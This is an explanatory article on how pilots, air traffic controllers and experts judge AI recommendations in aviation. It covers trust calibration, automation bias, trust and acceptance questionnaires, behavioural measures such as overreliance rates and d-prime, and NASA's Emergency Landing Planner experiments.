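# How Pilots, Controllers and Experts Evaluate AI Recommendations in Aviation, and How Their Trust Is Calibrated Before Deployment

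## What AI advice in aviation is, and what well-placed trust means

AI advice in aviation is an action that software proposes to a pilot, air traffic controller or other operations staff, who can accept or reject it. It might be an airport to land at, a route around a storm, or an instruction that keeps two aircraft apart. The person who decides stays responsible for the outcome, so developers and regulators have to find out, before the system enters service, whether that person can tell its good recommendations from its bad ones.

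### One decision: where to land with an engine out

Suppose an airliner loses one of its two engines in cruise and cannot hold its altitude on the other. The crew will probably have to divert, meaning land at an airport other than the planned destination, and they may have only minutes to choose one. An airliner at cruising speed covers about 14 kilometres a minute, so the airports within easy reach change while the pilots are still working through the checklist for the failure. Watts, Christmann and colleagues (2012), who tested a planning aid for such emergencies, note that the crew must also monitor the aircraft's systems, resolve any faults, control an aircraft that may be performing badly, and coordinate with the cabin crew.

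Software can do much of the search for a runway. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues describe a NASA system, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, that evaluates runways within 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) of an aircraft. It estimates the risk of each runway from its distance, the weather along the way and at the airport, runway length and surface, crosswind, terrain, and the number of people living under the approach path, then recommends one. NASA designed it for an operator on the ground who supports aircraft flying with fewer pilots, but the crew would face the same decision.

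The crew have to judge whether the recommendation rests on current information and whether it accounts for everything that matters. They do not need to redo the arithmetic, which the computer does faster. The second judgment is hard because many things can matter. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, lists factors that someone replanning a flight may have to consider, including forecast uncertainty, airport congestion, passengers' connections, and aircraft limits that the failure has changed. The main factors in NASA's planner do not include a passenger's need for a hospital. So a captain can have a good reason to refuse a recommendation that is correct by the software's criteria. Whether they accept or refuse it, the captain has final authority over the flight and answers for the result.

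### What advises pilots and controllers in 2026

The largest deployment so far is in traffic planning. In November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that it was extending its SMART system to all 22 centres that handle en route aircraft. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes how SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to spot congestion before it builds up. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send scheduling recommendations to a national command centre, which forwards them to individual facilities. Managers there, rather than controllers, decide whether to act on the recommendations. Controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft.

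Cockpit tools vary more in how far along they are. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) identified more than a dozen companies working on AI products for the cockpit, and some products for light aircraft are already on the market. Airbus signed an agreement with the French company Mistral AI in May 2026 that targets documentation and pilot assistance, according to the headline of Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish firm Kairós Aeroespacial, is the closest to the engine-failure case. It helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain, and was among ten finalists in a competition that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) held in September 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker."

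That sentence marks the boundary between advising and acting alone. An advisory system proposes an action and waits for a person, while an autonomous one carries it out itself, perhaps with someone watching. EASA's latest concept paper on AI, from June 2026, now extends to operations in which the human may be remote or absent. Some designs both advise and act, including CODA, an experimental assistant for controllers reviewed in *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025). CODA makes recommendations, but it can also take over non-critical aircraft when the traffic and measurements of the controller's brain activity, skin and pulse suggest that the workload is too high.

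The boundary can also blur without any change to the software. If a crew follow every recommendation without checking it, the system is in effect making the decisions, even if the manual puts the crew in charge.

### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Everyday speech and some of the research use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably. The usual distinction comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the advice, whether that is following it, checking it first or ignoring it.

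Lee and See treat trust as part of a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. For example, a pilot believes that the planner has up-to-date weather, feels ready to depend on it, intends to follow it, and then does or does not fly to the airport it proposed. Lee and See note that workload, operators' confidence in their own skill, and a lack of time to engage the system can all affect whether intention leads to action. A crew might follow advice they do not much trust because they are overloaded, or check advice they trust completely because they have ten spare minutes. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

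Acceptance can mean following a single recommendation or being willing to have the system at all. A captain may be glad to have a diversion planner on board but still reject an airport it proposes.

### When trust matches the system

Trust is useful when it matches what the system can do, which Lee and See call calibration. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in the system's performance produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function and the current situation, rather than to the system as a whole.

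An invented example shows why the extra properties matter. Suppose a diversion planner picks the best airport nine times in ten when its weather reports are fresh, and six times in ten when they are hours old. A pilot who meets both situations equally often always trusts the planner as though it were right about three times in four. That level of trust matches the planner's average but is wrong on every flight, because it is too low when the reports are fresh and too high when they are old. For a crew, then, calibrated trust has to match the planner's reliability in each case, since an average over a whole session can hide these mismatches.

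Sadler and colleagues subtly misstate Lee and See's definition of calibrated trust. They say trust is calibrated when it corresponds to the user's *understanding* of the system's capability, whereas Lee and See say it must correspond to the capability itself. If a pilot wrongly believes that a planner checks for closed runways, and trusts it accordingly, that trust counts as calibrated under the looser definition, even though the pilot could still be heading for a closed runway.

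### Too much trust and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for the two main errors people make in using automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a task without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it.

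Smith and colleagues found clear overreliance among professionals. They gave 30 airline pilots a computer aid for replanning a flight en route, in three versions that differed in when the computer offered help and how much. One version led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of plan. Since the pilots had the same profession and the same kind of task in each version, the result suggests that expertise alone doesn't ensure that pilots catch a bad recommendation, and that the design of the aid had much to do with whether they accepted it.

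Lee and See's example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and undermined their potential benefits. The cost was presumably mostly financial. In the engine-failure case, a crew that rejects the best airport may spend longer in a damaged aircraft, or land on a shorter runway in worse weather.

People sometimes have good reason to reject automation. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who ignored how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and a detector always catches it but also gives a false alarm on one healthy flight in 1,000. Over 10,000 flights, crews will see about ten false alarms and one real one. The detector seems very accurate, yet a pilot who has learned to doubt it will be right about ten times out of eleven, and will also doubt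 the one real alarm.

### Automation bias

One form of overreliance has a name of its own. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, use the term for errors that people make when they treat automated cues as a shortcut, in place of actively looking for information and weighing it. Errors of omission happen when a person misses a problem because the automation did not announce it. Errors of commission happen when a person follows an automated instruction without checking it, or in spite of other evidence against it. (Some later writers use the phrase more loosely. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, for one, defines it as a tendency to rely too much on AI systems.)

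In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error. Eighty undergraduates performed a simplified flying task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported waypoints. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka told this group that the aid sometimes failed but the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and only one student followed none.

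The students with the aid did better overall, although it did harm when it failed. They responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without it. They also underrated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. From the questionnaire alone, Skitka would naturally have concluded that they trusted the aid too little, but their behaviour suggested that they trusted it too much.

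The participants were students at a desktop computer, with no passengers at risk, so the exact rates should not be applied to airline crews. But professional experience does not obviously protect against relying too much on automation. Lee and See cite earlier work by Riley in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did because they were used to it.

### What a transparent system shows

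The common remedy is transparency, meaning how much a system shows about what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Jessie Chen and colleagues developed a three-level model of transparency, which Sadler and colleagues summarise. The model builds on an established account of situation awareness, in which a person notices the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and predicts what comes next.

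In the engine failure example, level 1 is what the system is doing or trying to do, which is to recommend a particular runway at a particular airport. Level 2 is the reason for that recommendation, for example that the nearer airport has a crosswind too strong for an aircraft in this condition. Level 3 is what the crew should expect next, such as landing in 18 minutes with rain arriving at about the same time.

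Chen and colleagues do not assume that an operator always needs all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough, and the delay from reading the reasons could outweigh their benefit. It is also uncertain how transparency affects trust. Sadler and colleagues cite some experiments in which showing more information changed users' trust and others in which it had no effect.

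A rise in trust is not obviously the right goal, because a fluent explanation can accompany a bad recommendation as easily as a good one. Level 2 needs to give the pilot a chance to notice, for example, that the reasoning depends on a three-hour-old weather report. The pilot also needs to know how often the system has been right in similar conditions. Lee and See call this kind of record performance information and count it among the main foundations of trust, alongside an understanding of how the system works and what its designers built it to do.

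### From interviews to approval

Developers usually gather evidence in stages, though the order varies. They typically begin by interviewing pilots or controllers about the job and the help they would want. Omissions, such as a planning tool that leaves out hospitals, cost least to discover at this stage. Interviews record what people expect to do with the advice, which may differ a good deal from what they do under pressure.

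In expert review, experienced people judge the system's recommendations, often without time pressure. Watts and colleagues compared their planning aid with experts' rankings of landing sites. They justified the comparison by arguing that the vast majority of trained pilots, given enough time, would agree on the best site. That assumption matters because if experts disagree, there is no agreed answer for judging whether a pilot was right to reject the advice.

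Human-in-the-loop simulation puts real operators in a simulated operation and measures what they decide. It is well suited to studying calibration because researchers can plant a wrong recommendation without endangering anyone. But the samples are small. Among the cockpit assistants that Causse and colleagues review, the simulator tests with a reported number of participants used between three and eight pilots. The developers of one of these assistants, AdaptiveCoPilot, based their design rules on a preliminary study with three expert pilots and then tested the assistant with eight others. In a group of five, one pilot who follows bad advice raises the overreliance rate by 20 percentage points.

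A flight trial adds real weather, radio traffic and consequences. Because the consequences are real, nobody can responsibly give a crew a bad diversion recommendation during an emergency. Flight trials therefore tend to provide more evidence about whether the system works and whether pilots want it than about whether pilots would catch its mistakes. Finally, a regulator decides whether the accumulated evidence is enough for approval. In Europe, the rules for AI in aviation are still in draft.

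Systems can also be deployed before this sequence is complete. In October 2026, more than two dozen US lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend SMART's first rollout, around Washington, until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards the system had to meet before going nationwide. The FAA announced the nationwide expansion 50 days after the first launch and, as Ryan reports, did not address the questions about testing and training. It did report that 180 flights had been rerouted, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. Because these figures cover only rerouted flights, they don't show how many recommendations managers rejected or whether they were right to reject them.

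Much of the research on trust has a similar gap. Suppose two pilots each receive ten recommendations, eight good and two bad. One accepts all ten, and the other accepts only the good ones. If researchers had shown them only the eight good recommendations, the pilots would have looked identical, and both might have reported high trust on the questionnaire afterwards. High trust is not a fault in itself. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people with a strong general tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for less trusting people. But researchers can't tell from a high trust score alone whether a pilot would refuse the wrong airport or fly to it. Any evaluation should therefore be judged on whether it showed well-placed trust or only high trust.

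## How trust, reliance and acceptance are measured

Researchers study how pilots and controllers respond to a machine's advice mainly by giving them questionnaires, usually after a simulator session, and by recording what they did with each recommendation. Questionnaires are the more common way to measure trust because they are quick and work with almost any system.

### The twelve-statement trust scale

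The best-known trust questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are unfavourable, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system." The other seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system."

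The usual score is the mean of the twelve ratings, with the unfavourable ones reversed so that a 2 becomes a 6. If a pilot rates a diversion planner 2 on all five unfavourable statements and 5 on all seven favourable ones, the score is (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) / 12, or about 5.4 out of 7.

Jian and colleagues wanted to build the scale from data, because earlier questionnaires had relied on their designers' theories of trust. They started with words. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English helped them choose 96 words related to trust, and 120 people at a university rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Other participants then compared 30 of the words in pairs. Jian and colleagues grouped the words that people considered similar, and wrote one statement for each of the twelve groups. ("Love" and "friendship" ended up in the group behind "The system is reliable.")

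This procedure reveals much about what people mean by trust but less about whether the scale measures it, because the participants were judging words, not a machine they had just used. According to the HRI Scale Database at George Mason University (2025), which publishes expert reviews of questionnaires, Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned words into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. Jian and colleagues said that the scale still needed validating. They suggested letting a system's performance deteriorate, then checking whether people both relied on it less and gave it lower ratings.

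Two of the statements cause problems for measuring calibration. Agreeing with "I am familiar with the system" raises the trust score, so a pilot who has spent a year learning a planner's faults scores higher for knowing it well. Agreeing with "I am wary of the system" lowers the score, although a pilot should be wary of a planner whose weather reports are hours old.

It is also unclear whether the scale measures one attitude or two. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because the words people linked to one were those they did not link to the other (the correlation was −0.95). But that result is about how people understand words, and a pilot might depend on a planner for its arithmetic and still suspect its weather data. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), Australian researchers analysed people's ratings of AI systems and found that the favourable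 and unfavourable statements formed two related groups, though they could not rule out that the wording of the statements caused this. If trust and distrust are separate attitudes, a middling score could come from a pilot with no strong views or from one with strong views in both directions.

The scale may also overstate trust. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings. A score of 5 is therefore not good evidence of high trust without a comparison, such as the same pilots' score for another version of the tool.

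Researchers often change the scale, which makes studies harder to compare. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undo the validation. NASA's work on emergency landing planners used a shorter set of statements, and *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) added up the ratings of eight statements for a total between 8 and 56.

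### SATI, and what controllers thought of the question

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, developed a questionnaire for controllers called the SHAPE Automation Trust Index, or SATI, described in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Goillau, Kelly and colleagues, 2003). Controllers mark their overall trust in the system on a line from 0% to 100% before and after a day of simulated traffic. They also rate the tool from −5 to +5 on reliability, accuracy, understanding, faith, liking, familiarity and robustness, then rank these seven factors by importance. Finally, they rate their trust in the tool, their colleagues, the simulated system, the pilots and themselves.

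That last set is useful because a controller may distrust a session for reasons unrelated to the advice. In one of the two SATI trials, technical problems the week before had left controllers with very little trust in the simulation, so their low scores reflected faults in the simulator as well as their opinion of the tools.

Four controllers took part in the first trial and twenty in the second. The twenty completed the form but objected to its premise. They said that they either trusted a tool or did not, that a trust level of 57% meant nothing to them, and that their confidence varied by degree. In a follow-up questionnaire, 78% agreed that they either trusted automation or did not, and 78% that they had various degrees of confidence in it. They said they would not use a tool they distrusted, and would use a trusted one if they had enough confidence in it for the situation.

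The all-or-nothing answer may have a legal reason. One controller said that after an accident a judge could ask why someone had relied on a tool they did not trust. Two former controllers who reviewed the form said that questions about an acceptable failure rate were impossible to answer, because any answer would endorse a system that might fail. So some controllers may have been describing the position they would have to defend at work, which could differ from how they felt about the tool.

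Goillau and colleagues drafted a new version with a yes-or-no question about trust, a percentage scale for confidence, and a question that the controllers had suggested: "Would you work live traffic with the tools?" This last question is better than most because it asks about a decision with consequences, but controllers in a simulator, where no lives are at risk, can only guess at the answer. At the time of the 2003 report, EUROCONTROL had not compared SATI scores with what controllers did, and the new version was untested. EUROCONTROL revised the questionnaire again in 2007.

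### Acceptance, workload and usability

The Controller Acceptance Rating Scale (CARS) measures whether controllers are willing to work with a system, not whether they accept a particular recommendation. NASA adapted it from the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. Controllers use written descriptions to give the system a single rating from 1 (unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). An 8, for example, means that the system is acceptable but has mildly unpleasant deficiencies, for which the controller has to compensate only minimally.

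Lee, Kerns and Bone (2001), in *Development and Validation of the Controller Acceptance Rating Scale (CARS)*, examined ratings of two tools. The first advised controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth on which runway arriving aircraft should use and in what order they should land. Its average rating was 7.8 across 166 ratings, collected from groups of five to seven controllers over 26 periods of traffic. Ratings were higher when controllers said they agreed with the runway advice, and lower when they thought the landing order was often wrong. The second tool predicted conflicts between aircraft and let controllers try out route changes. Twelve controllers tested it in a simulator and gave it an average rating of 8.33.

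CARS ratings do seem to reflect whether a tool helps. In the second study, the planning controllers found less structured traffic more acceptable when they had the tool, though their workload ratings showed no overall effect. But Lee and colleagues had not tested how CARS ratings respond to an unreliable tool, and listed this as future work. A high rating from controllers who never saw a serious error therefore doesn't show whether they would have noticed one.

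Researchers often collect workload ratings alongside trust ratings. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original method, the person rates each scale from 0 to 100, then chooses from each of the 15 possible pairs the scale that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight in the overall score. Many researchers skip the pairs and simply average the six ratings.

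Lower workload alone doesn't show how much a crew relies on an aid. The aid might have reduced effort by doing the arithmetic, as its designers intended, or the crew might have stopped checking its answers. Workload doesn't explain much of acceptance either. In the two CARS studies, it accounted for about 36% and 20% of the variation in controllers' acceptance ratings.

The System Usability Scale is more general still. *SUS: A Retrospective* recounts that John Brooke developed it at the Digital Equipment Corporation as a quick measure of how usable people found a computer system, and made it freely available to colleagues in 1986. Users rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with ten statements that alternate between favourable ("I think that I would like to use this system frequently") and unfavourable ("I found the system unnecessarily complex"). Each favourable statement scores its rating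 minus 1, and each unfavourable one scores 5 minus its rating. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100.

A pilot who gives every favourable statement 4 and every unfavourable one 2 gets 3 points for each of the ten statements, and those 30 points convert to a score of 75. The score is not a percentage. None of the statements is about whether the system's output is correct, so a diversion planner with a clear layout could score very well even if it recommended a closed runway.

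### How well trust scores predict reliance

There is less evidence that trust scores closely predict reliance than the popularity of trust questionnaires suggests. Stronger evidence would remove much of the need to record behaviour. Aeschbach, von Felten and colleagues (2024) note that researchers studying AI often have to use trust questionnaires that were adapted from other fields and have not been validated for AI. They describe the Jian scale as the most commonly used.

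*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports one of the more thorough attempts to validate a trust scale. In the first study, 270 people recruited online each read a short description of an AI system (a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan, or an app for medical diagnosis). The system performed well in some versions and badly in others. People who read about a system that performed well gave it trust scores 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher than people who read about one that performed badly. A statistical model that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in whether people *intended* to use the system. A three-statement version of the scale, tested later, gave similar results.

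These effects are large, but participants in the study didn't have to make any decisions. They rated whether "I can trust" the system and, shortly afterwards, rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation." These statements are similar in meaning, so a strong relationship between the ratings is unsurprising. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* acknowledges that people do not always act on their intentions, and calls for tests against actual behaviour.

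Measures of trust and reliance can give different results when researchers record both. Skitka's students underestimated how often their aid was right, yet they failed to catch most of its wrong instructions. Gutzwiller and colleagues caution that trust may not perfectly predict whether people rely on technology or respond to alarms.

The variety of questionnaires makes it hard to be more exact. A 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues, summarised in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, identified 30 separate scales for aspects of trust, plus many single questions. Researchers most often used measures they had created themselves. The recent validation work therefore supports using an established scale to compare people's attitudes to two systems, but it doesn't quantify how well a trust score predicts what a pilot will do with a particular recommendation.

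Even a strong correlation between scores and behaviour would not show whether trust is well calibrated. It would mean that people with higher scores accept more advice, but the additional advice they accept could be good, bad or a mix of both.

### Recording what people do

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of recommendations that a person follows. Agreement alone does not show reliance, because people would often have made the same choice without the machine. If eight in ten pilots would choose a certain airport unaided, 80% agreement with a planner that recommends it is no evidence that they relied on the planner. Researchers can measure this baseline by asking for each pilot's own choice before showing the advice, or by giving another group of pilots the same scenario without the advice.

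Ho and colleagues used finer measures of agreement. They asked pilots to judge how safe each possible diversion was and to rank the options, then compared the rankings with the planner's and with those of experts. A ranking shows whether a pilot who rejected the planner's first choice placed it second or near the bottom. All such measures need a standard for the right answer, so agreement between expert markers also matters, as when instructors mark AI controllers in Project Bluebird, a British research programme.

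Agreement with a recommendation does not show how a person reached the decision, so researchers also look at whether the person checked the source data, such as the weather report behind the recommendation, and whether they explored other options. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked pilots to think aloud while using a diversion aid. From the recordings, they coded whether each pilot considered only the first airport listed, the first few, or airports they had thought of themselves. They also noted whether pilots looked for evidence against the first option. Zhang and colleagues point out that these counts are probably too low, because people do not voice everything they do. Thinking aloud may also make pilots more careful than they would be on a normal flight.

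Eye tracking doesn't require the person to talk. A camera follows their gaze, and software works out which part of the display they are looking at and for how long. If a pilot accepts a recommended airport without ever looking at its weather report, the researcher can be fairly sure that the pilot didn't read it. Looking is harder to interpret, because a pilot can look straight at a report without noticing that it is three hours old.

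Pilots are sometimes right not to check a recommendation. Goillau and colleagues cite work by Moray and Inagaki showing that the rational strategy for a 100% reliable system is never to monitor it. Real systems are imperfect, but the same logic means that pilots should check some recommendations more than others. If they check more when the advice is more likely to be wrong, that is good evidence that their trust is calibrated.

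Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues timed pilots from when they called up the aid, or switched it to emergency mode, until they announced an airport. A quick decision might mean that the pilot accepted the advice blindly, that the choice was obvious, or that the pilot had already picked an airport in case something went wrong. Goillau and colleagues suggested inferring controllers' trust from how quickly they responded to a tool, or from whether they switched it on, provided researchers first established how those measures relate to trust.

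### Separating good judgement from agreement

Two proportions capture the errors that matter most:

- Overreliance = P(accept, given wrong advice), the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts.
- Underreliance = P(reject, given right advice), the share of right recommendations that a person rejects.

In a hypothetical example, two crews each receive 200 recommendations, 180 right and 20 wrong, over a long series of simulated flights.

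| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 180) | 171 | 162 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 19 | 4 |
| Overall agreement | 190/200 = 95% | 166/200 = 83% |
| Overreliance | 19/20 = 95% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Underreliance | 9/180 = 5% | 18/180 = 10% |

Crew A agrees with the system more often and would probably report higher trust. But it accepts 95% of both right and wrong advice, the same rates it would get by rejecting one recommendation in twenty at random, so its decisions don't depend on whether the advice is right. Crew B rejects twice as much good advice as Crew A, but it also rejects 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations.

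The statistic d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, expresses this difference as one number. In this theory, the crew forms an impression of how sound each recommendation is and accepts it if that impression is above some cut-off. Right advice tends to make a better impression than wrong advice, but the impressions overlap. d′ is the distance between the average impressions made by right and wrong advice, measured in standard deviations. It assumes that both sets of impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread.

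To calculate it, convert each acceptance rate into a z-score, its position on the standard normal curve, and subtract:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

For Crew A, both shares are 0.95, and z(0.95) is 1.64, so d′ = 1.64 − 1.64 = 0. For Crew B, the shares are 162/180 = 0.90 and 4/20 = 0.20. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ = 1.28 − (−0.84), or about 2.1. A crew could become more willing to accept advice in general without changing its d′, because moving the cut-off raises both acceptance rates.

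Counting correct decisions can rank the wrong crew higher. Crew B makes 178 correct decisions, by accepting 162 right recommendations and rejecting 16 wrong ones, while a crew that accepted all 200 would make 180. Blanket acceptance scores higher here only because 90% of the advice is right and every mistake counts the same. Compared with accepting everything, Crew B avoids 16 bad acceptances but makes 18 needless rejections. That is a good trade if accepting a bad airport is more than 1.125 times as bad as turning down a good one.

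For the same reason, d′ should not replace the two error rates. A developer who knows only that d′ is 2.1 can't tell whether the crew is more likely to accept a bad airport or refuse a good one, and the two errors may have very different consequences.

### Why researchers have to plant wrong advice

Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that pilots accept, so it is undefined if no recommendations were wrong. Waiting for errors to occur naturally is rarely practical. If a planner is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, and twelve pilots each see ten, there is only about an 11% chance that any of them will see an error. Researchers therefore have to insert errors deliberately. They also need to include correct recommendations, since a pilot who rejected everything would otherwise look perfect.

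The planted errors have to be believable. If the planning software recommends a runway in the sea, pilots will catch the error and the researcher will learn very little. It is more realistic for the software to lack information that the pilot has or could find out. In one of Ho and colleagues' scenarios, for example, a passenger needed medical care, but the software had no information about passengers.

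Researchers also have to decide what counts as accepting wrong advice. Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as overreliant only if they chose a problematic airport without considering the factor that the aid had left out. Counting everyone who chose the airport might include pilots who considered that factor and reasonably judged the airport acceptable. The narrower definition is closer to what researchers want to measure, but it requires them to work out what each pilot was thinking.

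With one recommendation in ten wrong, as in the example of the two crews, pilots would soon notice the planted errors and start checking everything. The same pilots could become much less watchful in service, where errors might be a hundred times rarer. Planting a single error after a run of good advice is closer to real use, but it yields only one observation per pilot.

### What zero errors among twelve pilots can prove

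Suppose that twelve pilots each receive one wrong recommendation and all twelve reject it. The observed overreliance rate is 0%, which sounds like excellent news. But if the true rate in the wider population of pilots is *p*, the chance that all twelve reject the advice is (1 − *p*)¹². The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹² = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

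The result is therefore compatible with a true overreliance rate of up to about 22%, or more than one pilot in five. The bound falls slowly as the number of pilots grows:

| Pilots tested, none overreliant | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Giving each pilot more wrong recommendations adds less information than the number of observations suggests, because ten decisions by one pilot are not independent. If twelve pilots each rejected ten wrong recommendations, the same formula, which assumes independence, would give a bound of about 2.5% from the 120 observations. But in the extreme case, some pilots accept everything and the rest check everything. One trial would then show which kind a pilot is, the other nine would add no information, and the bound would still be 22%.

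Small samples are also uninformative when a crew accepts a few wrong recommendations. Crew B accepted 4 of its 20, and even if those decisions were independent, the 95% interval for its overreliance would run from about 6% to 44%. With its acceptance of correct advice held at 90%, its d′ could range from about 1.4 to 2.9.

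## NASA's emergency landing planner: what explanations did to pilots' trust

Research on explaining diversion advice to pilots largely starts with two experiments that NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory reported between 2014 and 2016. Both used NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, software that ranks runways for an aircraft in trouble, and varied how many of the reasons for the ranking pilots could see. Pilots reported more trust when they saw more of the reasons, but it is less clear whether the extra trust was justified.

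### How the planner scores a runway

NASA designed the planner for damaged aircraft, whose pilots can no longer rely on their usual sense of what the aircraft can do. *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, by Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, describes the first version. The planner searches for a path to each runway within range and ranks the options by expected deaths on board and on the ground. It calculates expected deaths by estimating the chance of getting safely through each stage of the flight.

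The planner assumes that the chance of keeping control en route falls with every nautical mile, and faster in bad weather. For each mile of bad weather, it multiplies the chance by 0.9^S, where S is the severity of the storm, ice or turbulence, from 1 (light) to 5 (extreme), so even an undamaged aircraft has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of keeping control through one mile of extreme weather. Each turn lowers the chance slightly more.

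On approach, cloud and visibility matter most. An airport scores 1 for cloud if the cloud base is at least 1,000 feet above the altitude at which the crew must decide whether to land, and 0 if the base is below that altitude. The visibility score rises linearly from 0 at half a mile to 1 at 3 miles, so visibility of 1 mile scores (1 − 0.5)/2.5 = 0.2. If the approach passes over a city, the planner also counts the people a crash could kill.

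For the landing, the planner estimates that an aircraft needs about 40 feet of runway for each knot of approach speed minus headwind. An aircraft approaching at 170 knots into a 20-knot headwind therefore needs 40 × 150 = 6,000 feet, and water, snow or ice can double that. When a runway is too short, its factor is the actual length divided by the length needed. If ice doubles the length needed to 12,000 feet, for example, a 7,000-foot runway scores 7,000/12,000, or 0.58. Length beyond what is needed doesn't raise the factor. The planner also lowers the scores of narrow runways, runways with a strong crosswind, and airports with poor emergency services.

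Many of these numbers were guesses. For example, the first version assumed that a damaged aircraft had a 1% chance per mile of deteriorating further and losing control. Over 100 miles, that leaves a 37% chance of staying in control (0.99¹⁰⁰). Meuleau and colleagues called the scores a rough way to rank the options and did not intend to show them to pilots. But later experiments showed pilots a percentage from the planner, and it changed their behaviour more than anything else on the screen.

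### The appeal of a long runway

In 2010, five teams of airline pilots tried the planner in a full-motion simulator, flying aircraft with wing or tail damage. In *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues compared it with two simpler aids. One listed nearby airports by runway length, and the other ranked runways but ignored the weather along the way and gave no route.

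In mild weather, the planner did not measurably improve on the simpler aids, although pilots preferred it and felt it reduced their workload. In bad weather, it generally sped up decisions. In a few of the hardest cases, pilots needed more than 20 minutes with the simplest aid and 4 to 5 minutes with the planner.

Many pilots in the experiment also preferred a long runway in poor weather to a shorter one in good weather. Several teams chose Colorado Springs for its 13,000-foot runway, although the planner ranked it low because of a strong crosswind and 1-mile visibility in blowing snow. Nearly all of these attempts ended in a fatal crash in the simulator. The planner's first choice had only 7,000 feet of runway, but it had good visibility and a strong headwind, and the crews who chose it generally landed safely. Under the first version's formulas, the visibility alone would cut Colorado Springs'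 score to a fifth of the maximum, and the extra runway would not offset any of that loss.

This was a clear case of underreliance, although the planner was not right about everything. Meuleau and colleagues concluded that it should penalise crosswinds more heavily when the rudder is damaged. The cockpit screen also had room only for a two-letter code for each main risk, such as CE for low cloud, and did not show how serious the risk was. Ho and colleagues suggested that the pilots might have chosen differently with that information.

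Pilots asked for reasons when they used a later version of the planner. *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations* (Dao, Koltai and colleagues, 2015) reports the views of 35 airline pilots who used the planner at a ground station to help a captain flying alone. In about a quarter of the trials, pilots did not report understanding why the planner made its top recommendation. One commented, "No clue why the recommendations were picked." More than 80% looked at at least one alternative before accepting the top choice, but the script required them to accept it, so the study couldn't show whether they would otherwise have refused it.

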